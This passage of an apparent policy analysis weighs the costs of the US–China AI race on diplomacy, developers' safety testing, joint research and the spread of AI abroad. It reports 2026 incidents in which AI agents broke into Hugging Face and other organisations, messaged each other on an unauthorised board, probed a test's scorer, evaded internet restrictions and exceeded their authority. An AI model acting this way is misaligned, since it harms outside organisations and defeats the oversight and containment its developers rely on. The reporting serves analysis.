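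There is less evidence on the effects of rhetoric. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 opened by saying the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan appeared. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said it had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is the effect the spiral model predicts, but it is one person's impression. Harsh language did not rule out later talks. Bessent wrote earlier in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, but by September he was proposing the incident channel.

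Rivalry has also led the two countries to build separate groups of partners. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that included a promise to cooperate against theft and smuggling. Mao Ning of the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings. A future agreement would have to work across both groups, and the members of each now have some reason to prefer their own rules.

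Analysts quoted by CNA thought the chance of more cooperation was shrinking. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said talks on AI safety had probably become less likely because of a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China, and because Beijing did not know whom to deal with in a divided administration. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected relations to become more confrontational when the new Congress met in January. Both worried that American politics would leave Xi without a reliable partner, though neither expected him to reject cooperation in principle.

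### Did pressure bring Beijing to the table?

Supporters of racing can read the same events as a success. In their view, China talks because it is behind and wants relief from American controls, so the United States should keep up the pressure and extend its lead.

China's interest in relief from US tariffs and export controls is well documented. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that in May Beijing was trying to head off new ones. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. In November Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, described Trump as Xi's best hope of stopping a spiral of new controls, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi's agreement to the first AI talks, a month after Washington tightened its controls in 2023, also fits this account.

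Pressure can bring a government to a summit without making it more willing to limit its AI. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation criticized US export controls. Showing that pressure produces restraint would require a case in which China first refused a limit and then accepted it as the controls tightened, and the public record contains none. Beijing agreed to the nuclear statement and the incident channel fairly soon after Washington publicly asked for them, and both required it to give up very little.

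Chinese pressure has also worked on the United States. China's rare-earth controls helped bring about the 2025 truce, in which Washington suspended one of its own restrictions. If concessions under pressure show that pressure works, this concession supports the case of Chinese hardliners as much as that of American ones.

A larger US lead might still change Beijing's calculation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. His argument implies that China might accept more if it gave up hope of catching up. But a larger lead might also make China more afraid of what the United States would do with it, and the theory of preventive war warns of this danger.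 The talks so far don't show which effect would be stronger.

### How long did racing delay agreement?

The opposite claim, that the two countries lost years by racing, is most convincing for the incident channel. The United States could have proposed one in Geneva, and China would have had little reason to refuse a system that restricted neither country's AI. Officials could then have spent two years on thresholds and staffing, and might have had a working channel before the incidents of July 2026.

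Racing would not account for the whole delay, though, because a presidential election, a tariff war and the dispute over Taiwan all interrupted contact in those years. The delay also seems to have done little harm so far, since the incidents that VOA describes involved Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, not Chinese systems. The harm would have been much greater if an American AI agent had shut down a Chinese hospital while the two governments had no channel for discussing it.

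Other possible agreements differ in how far either side seems to have wanted them:

| Possible agreement | United States | China | Was an agreement forgone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working incident channel | Proposed it in September 2026 | Accepted | Probably delayed, by up to 28 months |
| A published rule that people must approve major military operations | Reports a spoken understanding | Calls for human control of weapons | Plausibly, since both support the principle |
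| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | No known offer | No known offer | Plausibly, since both have already renounced such weapons |
| An exchange of testing methods | Expected one in November 2026 | No public answer | Too early to tell |
| A cap on training or a slower pace | Trump rejected slowing down | No known offer | Apparently not, on the terms discussed so far |
| Easier access to chips in return for verified limits | Treated chip controls as a separate matter | Wanted the access but offered no limits | Unknown, because nobody proposed it |

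The first three agreements would be useful but would leave both countries free to build AI as fast as they liked. Most of the avoidable costs of racing depend on the last two. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", so an agreement to slow down failed on the American side, whatever Beijing wanted. If he would have refused limits even with a willing rival, then any misjudgment of China did not cause that failure.

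Trading chips for limits is different, because each government wanted something the other could give. Xi had asked for looser controls, and American officials worried about dangerous Chinese models. But Washington never tested Beijing by offering to ease chip controls in return for a verified ceiling on training. The risk was that China could have kept the chips and broken the agreement. Yet Washington was already willing to license sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips to China without asking for any limit on AI in return.

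## Safety testing by AI developers under competitive pressure

Governments negotiate over AI, but companies decide how long to test an AI system and when to release it. If racing makes AI less safe, as the formal models predict, there should be some sign of it in developers' records.

### How long developers test

OpenAI says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training ended in 2022 and before it released the model in March 2023. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that the company had fitted the main safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week that May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

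*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, a Financial Times article from April 2025, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days for work that used to take months. Some had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, wrote that it had examined o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools.

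OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests. Automated tests can finish in hours, and OpenAI also knew less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from o3, so the fall from six months to a week overstates the loss of scrutiny. But automated tests find only what their designers thought to look for, so they would probably have missed a danger that took experts two months to notice.

The Financial Times blamed competition, but not all the competitors were Chinese. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The clearest sign of Chinese competition's influence came in January 2025. After DeepSeek released r1, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases", though he didn't say that it would test them less.

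### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In April 2025 the company added a clause that lets it adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

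The last condition stops two companies with the same clause from driving each other to weaken their safeguards without limit, because each must remain more careful than its least careful rival. If that rival has almost no safeguards, however, both companies could still weaken theirs a great deal. A reckless release by any leading developer would trigger the clause, whether the developer is in California or China.

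In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the best documentary evidence that competition has weakened a safety policy. Like OpenAI's clause, the lead condition doesn't depend on the competitor's nationality.

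Competition can also limit what outsiders see. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully kept its promise, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

### What poor containment cost in 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents, including many that didn't join the attack, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

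The July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, as Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worries more about a swarm with the same goals and greater abilities. He thinks that in six to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but the attack makes this type of accident hard to dismiss.

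At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

No published finding clearly attributes these incidents to haste. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and Anthropic pointed to faulty configuration. Hurried teams make more configuration errors, but so do inexperienced ones, and few engineers had supervised a thousand agents at once. Evidence that racing was to blame might be a record showing that engineers asked for more time to secure the tests and managers refused because a competitor was close.

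Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers it irrelevant whether the year's hacks came from uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence. That may be true for deciding whether to slow down, but the distinction matters a good deal when estimating the costs of racing, because an accident that would have happened on a relaxed schedule isn't one of them.

### Pauses in spite of the race

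Developers also held back several times in 2026, although their competitors were close. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's later decisions in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) covers Anthropic's delay in November.

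| Developer and month | What it held back | Planned length | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it had better safeguards | An agent that evaded internet restrictions |
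| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority |
| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

These decisions count against the idea that a company in a race can never wait. Most of them followed an embarrassing failure, though, so they are better evidence that developers react to danger than that they prevent it. The November delay is the best counterexample. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January with its work on security and alignment (making a system act as its designers intend).

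Investors seem to have accepted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the announcement came with a proposal for new laws that would also have restrained Anthropic's competitors.

Google did not join in, although Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's call for a slower pace in September. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

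### How far a lead lets the United States slow down

Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, so the time available for safety depends directly on the US–China race. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons for fearing a Chinese lead, which are that Chinese developers would take the risks American companies were carefully avoiding and that, if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily.

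Suppose Chinese developers keep their present speed while American ones move at half of theirs. The American lead then shrinks by half a month every month. With the current lead of roughly four to seven months, the United States could keep this up for between eight and 14 months before China drew level:

| American speed | A four-month lead lasts | A seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 16 months | 28 months |
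| Half of normal | 8 months | 14 months |
| Complete stop | 4 months | 7 months |

In every row, by the time China catches up, the United States has delayed its AI by the length of its original lead. A gentler slowdown spreads that delay over a longer period without adding to it. A government that wanted to stay two months ahead could delay by only two to five months.

Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. A lead of four to seven months is five to 20 months short of that. Even by his own estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which at best matches the low end of what he wants.

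One way to close the gap is to lengthen the lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei thinks chip controls and better protection against theft could do this over the next three to five years. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes two scenarios Anthropic published for 2028. In one, Washington closes the loopholes in its controls and the lead grows to between 12 and 24 months. That would give Amodei the year or two he wants, but probably too late, because he expects much more dangerous swarms within a year.

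The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader would pause but the trailing state would use the pause to speed up. In that model, the trailing state changes course when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. If this is right, showing Beijing evidence about accidents could do more to bring about a slowdown than another chip rule.

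The United States could delay AI development for longer without losing its lead if China also slowed down. If China slowed by one month for every month the United States did, the lead would never shrink, and both countries could take a year or two for safety work. If China slowed by half as much, a lead of four to seven months would allow the United States a delay of eight to 14 months.

Some of this could happen without an agreement, because Chinese developers rely partly on copying American work. According to ChinaTalk, the American lead might even grow if American companies kept building at full speed but held new models back for testing. Limits on computing power would use up part of the lead, though probably not all of it. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a roughly nine-to-one American advantage in computing power will matter more as AI takes over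 research, since more chips will mean more AI systems doing research. He also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States couldn't, or if export controls failed.

Amodei doesn't rule out an agreement with China. Kumari reports that he would require either strong verification or terms so narrow that cheating couldn't bring a decisive military advantage. He considers a broad slowdown much harder to agree on, because each side could gain so much by breaking it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a second essay, from November, in which he again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, he would not stop even if China were willing to.

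### Does a lead buy safety?

In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead of a year or two, because a lead of only a month or two would leave almost no time for safety work.

This argument has some force because researchers learn most from models that resemble the dangerous ones. Amodei says that using a slowdown for alignment research in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but acknowledges this point, and adds that advanced AI might do some of the safety research itself. A month saved today could therefore be worth more in a few years.

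But Aschenbrenner's leader would have to stop racing for that month just as the prize came within reach, when its fear of the rival would probably be strongest. Developers have broken similar promises. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise.

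They also doubt that a single period of caution would be enough. Catastrophe could come from an AI takeover, people misusing AI they control, a preventive war, or changes that slowly leave machines in charge. Extra months of alignment research mainly help prevent a takeover. The danger may also arise long after the first general system, so a leader could use up its whole lead before the worst risk appeared.

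They also object to treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a state's own decision affects what its opponent does.

Suppose general AI is 36 months away for the United States and China is six months behind. If American racing leads both countries to double their speed, the remaining time falls to 18 months and the American lead falls to three months. Racing a rival that would have accepted restraint could then shorten the lead that was supposed to provide time for safety work. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the United States speeds up by more than China does in response.

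*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI don't last long enough to justify giving up safety rules. It cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a gap of 2%, like Stanford's 2.7%, could still mean a lead of several months. Bauschard finds a deeper problem in Amodei's position, which is that someone who fears AI will escape human control can't also assume that the winner's AI will obey the winner. The same problem applies to Aschenbrenner's position.

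Aschenbrenner's argument holds if the rival is unwilling, the lead is large and the leader stops to use it. The pauses of 2026 show that companies sometimes stop, but no company planned to stop for anywhere near a year. If the rival would accept restraint, both countries could get the same time for safety research without first racing for it.

### American rivals and Chinese ones

An agreement with China would not end competition between American companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the danger on a handful of companies racing for customers and investors. He also notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

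A company that slows down alone can spare only its lead over its nearest competitor in any country. Suppose researchers want 12 extra months, a company is two months ahead of its closest American rival, and the United States is six months ahead of China. The time available for safety work is then:

| | No American limit on pace | A limit for all American developers |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps racing | 2 months | 6 months |
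| China matches any American slowdown | 2 months | 12 months |

In this example, China's willingness to accept restraint makes no difference unless the United States also limits its own companies. An agreement binding both American and Chinese companies would provide ten more months for safety testing. The United States could have gained four of those months by passing a law, whatever China did, so misjudging China accounts for the loss of the other six.

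Anthropic's conduct suggests that American rivals are a tighter constraint than China. Its six-week delay used between a fifth and about a third of the estimated American lead over China, yet Amodei called the delay "very substantial". The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The company also makes each new frontier model wait 14 days before it may help with research on later ones, except for safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days among its principles for legislation, though Congress can't impose that on Chinese companies. Amodei seems willing to wait at least 46 days longer if his American competitors must do the same. Part of the difference may instead be because people who propose laws often ask for more than they expect to get.

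American companies can't easily solve this alone, because an agreement between competitors to limit progress could break antitrust law. Amodei has asked for a waiver. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that rules of the kind Amodei wants would let the largest developers shut out smaller ones, according to Freedom Bunker.

The race with China may lower safety indirectly by making AI laws harder to pass. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that opponents of AI legislation were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban never became law. Abiri reports that its supporters warned of losing the race to China without it. A Chinese commitment to restraint that Americans could verify would have answered that warning.

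A Chinese agreement to slow down might not have changed many votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. When President Trump rejected Amodei's plan in September 2026, he called the fear of AI a "hoax" and complained that regulation would bankrupt the industry. He could have made either objection even if China had already agreed to slow down.

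## The decline of US–China research exchange

Universities and institutes do much of the AI safety research that companies don't, and American and Chinese scientists have done some of it together. Since about 2018, both governments have come to see more of this contact as a security problem. Political scientists call this securitization. Once officials present a subject as a threat to national security, they can justify secrecy and controls that would otherwise seem excessive.

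### How security rules reduce contact

Some American rules stop contact outright. Since June 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers whose institutions it links to the Chinese military. US sanctions keep hundreds of Chinese universities and companies from buying a wide range of advanced American technology, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*.

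Investigations discourage contact that is still legal. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, asked universities to look into undeclared foreign support. Three months later the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran until early 2022. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) points out that few of its cases included espionage charges. Many involved scientists who hadn't declared all their Chinese posts and income.

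*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that the NIH inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists by July 2021, most of them over links with China. Many more scientists became cautious, and most of the 12 interviewed for the paper were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some felt they had to choose between federal money and Chinese partners, because a mistake on a form could lead to an investigation.

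Research exchange in AI faces a further barrier because the developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Much of this secrecy is commercial, and it shuts out American academics as well as Chinese ones.

China has changed too. Its five-year plan for 2016–20 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since then have not had one, according to the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomatic engagement. The institute warns against concluding from this that Beijing no longer cares about cooperation.

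### What the investigations cost

To measure the damage in the United States, Jia and colleagues compared two groups of life scientists before and after 2018: 35,140 who had written papers with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked with foreign co-authors but none in China. Relative to the second group, the first published 2.1% fewer medical and life-science papers after 2018, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%.

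Both groups had collaborators abroad, so the pandemic's general disruption of international science can't explain the difference. China's own pandemic restrictions are harder to rule out, but the decline began in 2019 and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners. Scientists at universities with publicly reported investigations fared no worse than those elsewhere, which suggests that fear did more damage than the investigations. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were worse or other scientists had become less willing to cite them.

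Aghion and colleagues studied the Chinese side of these partnerships by comparing researchers in China who had often worked with Americans with others in China who had often worked with Europeans. After 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by 6% relative to the second group's, and its number of papers in leading journals fell by about 9% on the same basis. The growth of Chinese science and China's pandemic rules affected both groups, so neither can easily explain the gap. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH inquiries and other American measures of the time.

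Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the partnerships had not been lost. The loss in total Chinese output was only about 4%. They acknowledge that Li and Wang, who used a similar design in 2024, found a considerably smaller effect.

In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues tracked whether scientists with Chinese surnames left the United States, using the affiliations on their papers. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and by 75% after the China Initiative began, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*. By 2021, two-thirds of those leaving were going to China. The study had no comparison group, so the pandemic and better jobs in China could explain part of the increase.

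Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and engineers and computer scientists were more likely than others to feel this way. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer the online survey, so its percentages could be too high.

| Study | Who was affected | Comparison | Change after 2018 |
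|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with Chinese co-authors | US life scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2.1% fewer papers, about 10% fewer citations |
| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with US co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | 6% fewer citations, about 9% fewer papers in leading journals |
| Xie and colleagues | US scientists of Chinese descent | Earlier years only | 75% more departures |

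### Joint papers on AI

None of these three studies isolates AI. Counts of joint AI papers are more specific to AI, but they lack comparison groups. Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, counted 9,660 AI papers by American and Chinese co-authors in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. No other pair of countries wrote nearly as many. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the next edition of the index found the total had grown by only 2.1% since 2020, the smallest rise in a decade. The paper also links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to fewer US–China partnerships.

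Other studies date the start of the decline differently. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian defence think tank ASPI, finds that joint research on critical technologies peaked in 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, followed by a split into two camps.

US and Chinese researchers at the top of the AI field evidently still work together. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, Will Knight of *Wired* found US–China collaboration in 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

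A falling share can also be misleading. If Chinese scientists publish twice as many papers but write the same number with Americans, the joint share of Chinese papers halves even though no partnership has ended. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with international co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it examined, and concludes that much of the decline comes from the growth of Chinese science. The share fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security rules aimed at sensitive technology were the main cause, one would expect the larger fall in engineering.

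American policy probably accounts for part of the decline in joint AI papers, alongside the growth of China's own research. Aghion and colleagues show that the American share of co-authors on Chinese papers dropped sharply from 2018, while the European share kept rising. If Chinese scientists had simply needed foreign co-authors less, both shares should have fallen. No count shows how much of the decline is due to each cause.

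### A narrower agreement, a conference ban and a blocked model

The United States and China signed their science and technology agreement in 1979, their first after normalising relations (Lim, 2024). It lapsed in August 2024, and that December the two countries extended it for five years in a narrower form. The State Department said the new version covered only basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, a category in which Washington includes AI. Universities don't need the agreement to write AI papers together, but government agencies that wanted to study AI safety jointly would probably need a separate arrangement.

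In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it could not accept papers from anyone on an American sanctions list, or affiliated with someone on it. The list included 873 Chinese entities, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The China Computer Federation called on researchers to boycott the conference. China's main association of scientists stopped funding travel to the conference and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers as evidence of achievement in its programmes.

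Within days NeurIPS apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and revised the text. The episode shows how an organisation afraid of breaking sanctions law can go further than the law requires. Some resentment remained after the correction. The Wire China (2026) quotes a member of the conference's organising committee, who wrote: "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

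On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US export control on a specific frontier model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

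Anthropic believed the government feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. The company said it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow flaw, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary confirmed this.

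The order seems to have been more about hacking in general than about Chinese science. Researchers in China lost little, because Anthropic already refused to serve customers there. But foreigners do much of America's AI research. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), studies of leading papers show that researchers originally from China contribute at least as much to American AI output as those from the United States. A similar but longer ban could have kept many of them from studying the newest models.

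### Has safety research lost anything?

There seems to be no published measurement of any loss to AI safety research from this decline. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) has the closest data. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American safety researchers and was still the largest in the latest data. But the data exclude 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete, so they can't show whether the partnership shrank as tensions over AI grew. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, which limits how much the field could lose directly.

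Scientists and officials have also kept some contact through international bodies. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. The first full International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence published in January 2025, drew on advisers from about 30 countries, including the United States and China. The exchange has continued at meetings such as the one in Beijing where Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio proposed limits on self-improving AI. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay in China Focus, claims that joint research on AI governance increased under the second Trump administration while cooperation on policy broke down.

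Joint testing between the United States and China has been weaker. The network of government AI safety institutes that began work in November 2024 included the United States, Britain and eight other members, but not China. Its members have tested models together and compared methods, but China's own association has had no equal place in that work. The two countries may therefore be developing tests whose results they can't easily compare.

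Open publication makes up for some of the lost exchange. American and British government testers could examine GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without Beijing's help because the Chinese developers had published the weights. American models also reach Chinese researchers. Knight found that Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, featured in 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS. Chinese institutions are publishing more on alignment and on how models work internally, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, and anyone can read those papers.

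Published papers do not fully replace contact between researchers. According to Aghion and colleagues, Flynn and others found that Chinese authors cited American papers less after the China Initiative began, although the papers were as easy to get as before. Papers also rarely describe failed experiments or accidents inside companies, which safety researchers may most want to hear about. Any claim that such losses have made an AI system more dangerous is an inference.

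### Theft, military use and what rivals can share

The case for restriction is that open research helps a military rival. A Chinese partner might take unpublished results home or apply them to weapons, and American taxpayers might have paid for the work. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon 2026) cites a House committee report that accuses the Defense Department of failing to protect research from such risks. CSIS warns of a chilling effect on science but accepts that limits on Chinese access may be desirable for national security, whatever their other drawbacks.

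The China Initiative is poor evidence for that case. Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the campaign had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets passing to China. Its defenders could reply that it deterred thefts nobody can count. Even so, the United States could have acted against theft without alarming thousands of life scientists who had broken no rule, and avoiding much of that damage required no agreement with China.

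People who favour racing may count part of the damage as a gain, because the restrictions also hurt Chinese science. The restrictions probably hurt Chinese science more than American science, since about 146,000 researchers in China worked with Americans in 2018, while 99,000 Americans worked with Chinese partners. But if China was willing to accept restraint on AI, both countries lost research for an advantage that the United States didn't need. An AI agreement would not have prevented all of this loss, because a government can keep to a limit on AI training and still steal medical or military research.

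Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety work rivals could share at an acceptable risk. Some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also improve the model's performance. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can reveal secrets about the weapons themselves. A partner could also hide a weakness in software that the two sides build together.

They conclude that two areas may be suitable: shared protocols, and methods for verifying what an AI developer is doing. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made an accident less likely and were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the bombs.

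Joint work on verification could also help each government trust the tools that come out of it. Chinese engineers who had helped design a monitoring device could better assure Beijing that it wasn't a spying tool. If fear of contact between researchers stops that work, even governments that both want restraint may have no way to check that the other is exercising it.

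## How racing spreads AI capabilities to third parties

The United States and China share less research with each other than they used to, but their models and chips now reach people all over the world. Each wants others to build on its technology, and this competition gives outsiders abilities that few could have developed so soon. Most will use AI for ordinary work, but some will use it for crime, terrorism or smaller wars.

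### Competing for users with free models

A company that publishes a model's weights can win users quickly, because anyone can run the model without paying the company or sending it data. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025 and then pulled away:

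| Total downloads by | Chinese models | American models | European models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 97 million | 177 million | 65 million |
| March 2026 | 1,150 million | 723 million | 163 million |

By February 2026, developers were also basing 70% of new adaptations on Chinese models. In scientific papers that used models from a single family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

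Download counts are a poor measure of dangerous capability because a criminal group needs to download a strong model only once. Automated software also fetches the same models repeatedly, and about three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models.

The Chinese and American governments both see open models as a way to gain influence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the Shanghai AI conference to "encourage open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing". He has presented China to developing countries as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government said that open models had geostrategic value and called for leading American ones. OpenAI released two open models within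 two weeks, though it had announced in March that it planned to. Lambert and Brand found that the larger one drew far more downloads than is typical for its size, so outsiders now have strong models from both countries.

### Selling chips and complete AI systems

Chips let other countries train and run their own models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Under it, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government can help with loans and diplomacy. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

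The largest deals have been in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. Either company could train a capable model with that many chips, though the leading American companies use far more.

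China could not have replaced the American supply of chips to the Gulf states in the short term, though supporters of the sales warned that those states would otherwise buy from the Chinese company Huawei. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering buyers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand of its older chips.

Chip exports are easier to control than published models. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting conditions to the Gulf sales, and it can refuse to license more chips if a buyer violates those conditions. Racing also leads Washington to restrict computing power abroad, as with the licensing rule of November 2026. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that China's commerce ministry complained that American limits on remote access to computing power interfere with China's cooperation with other countries.

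### Distillation and theft

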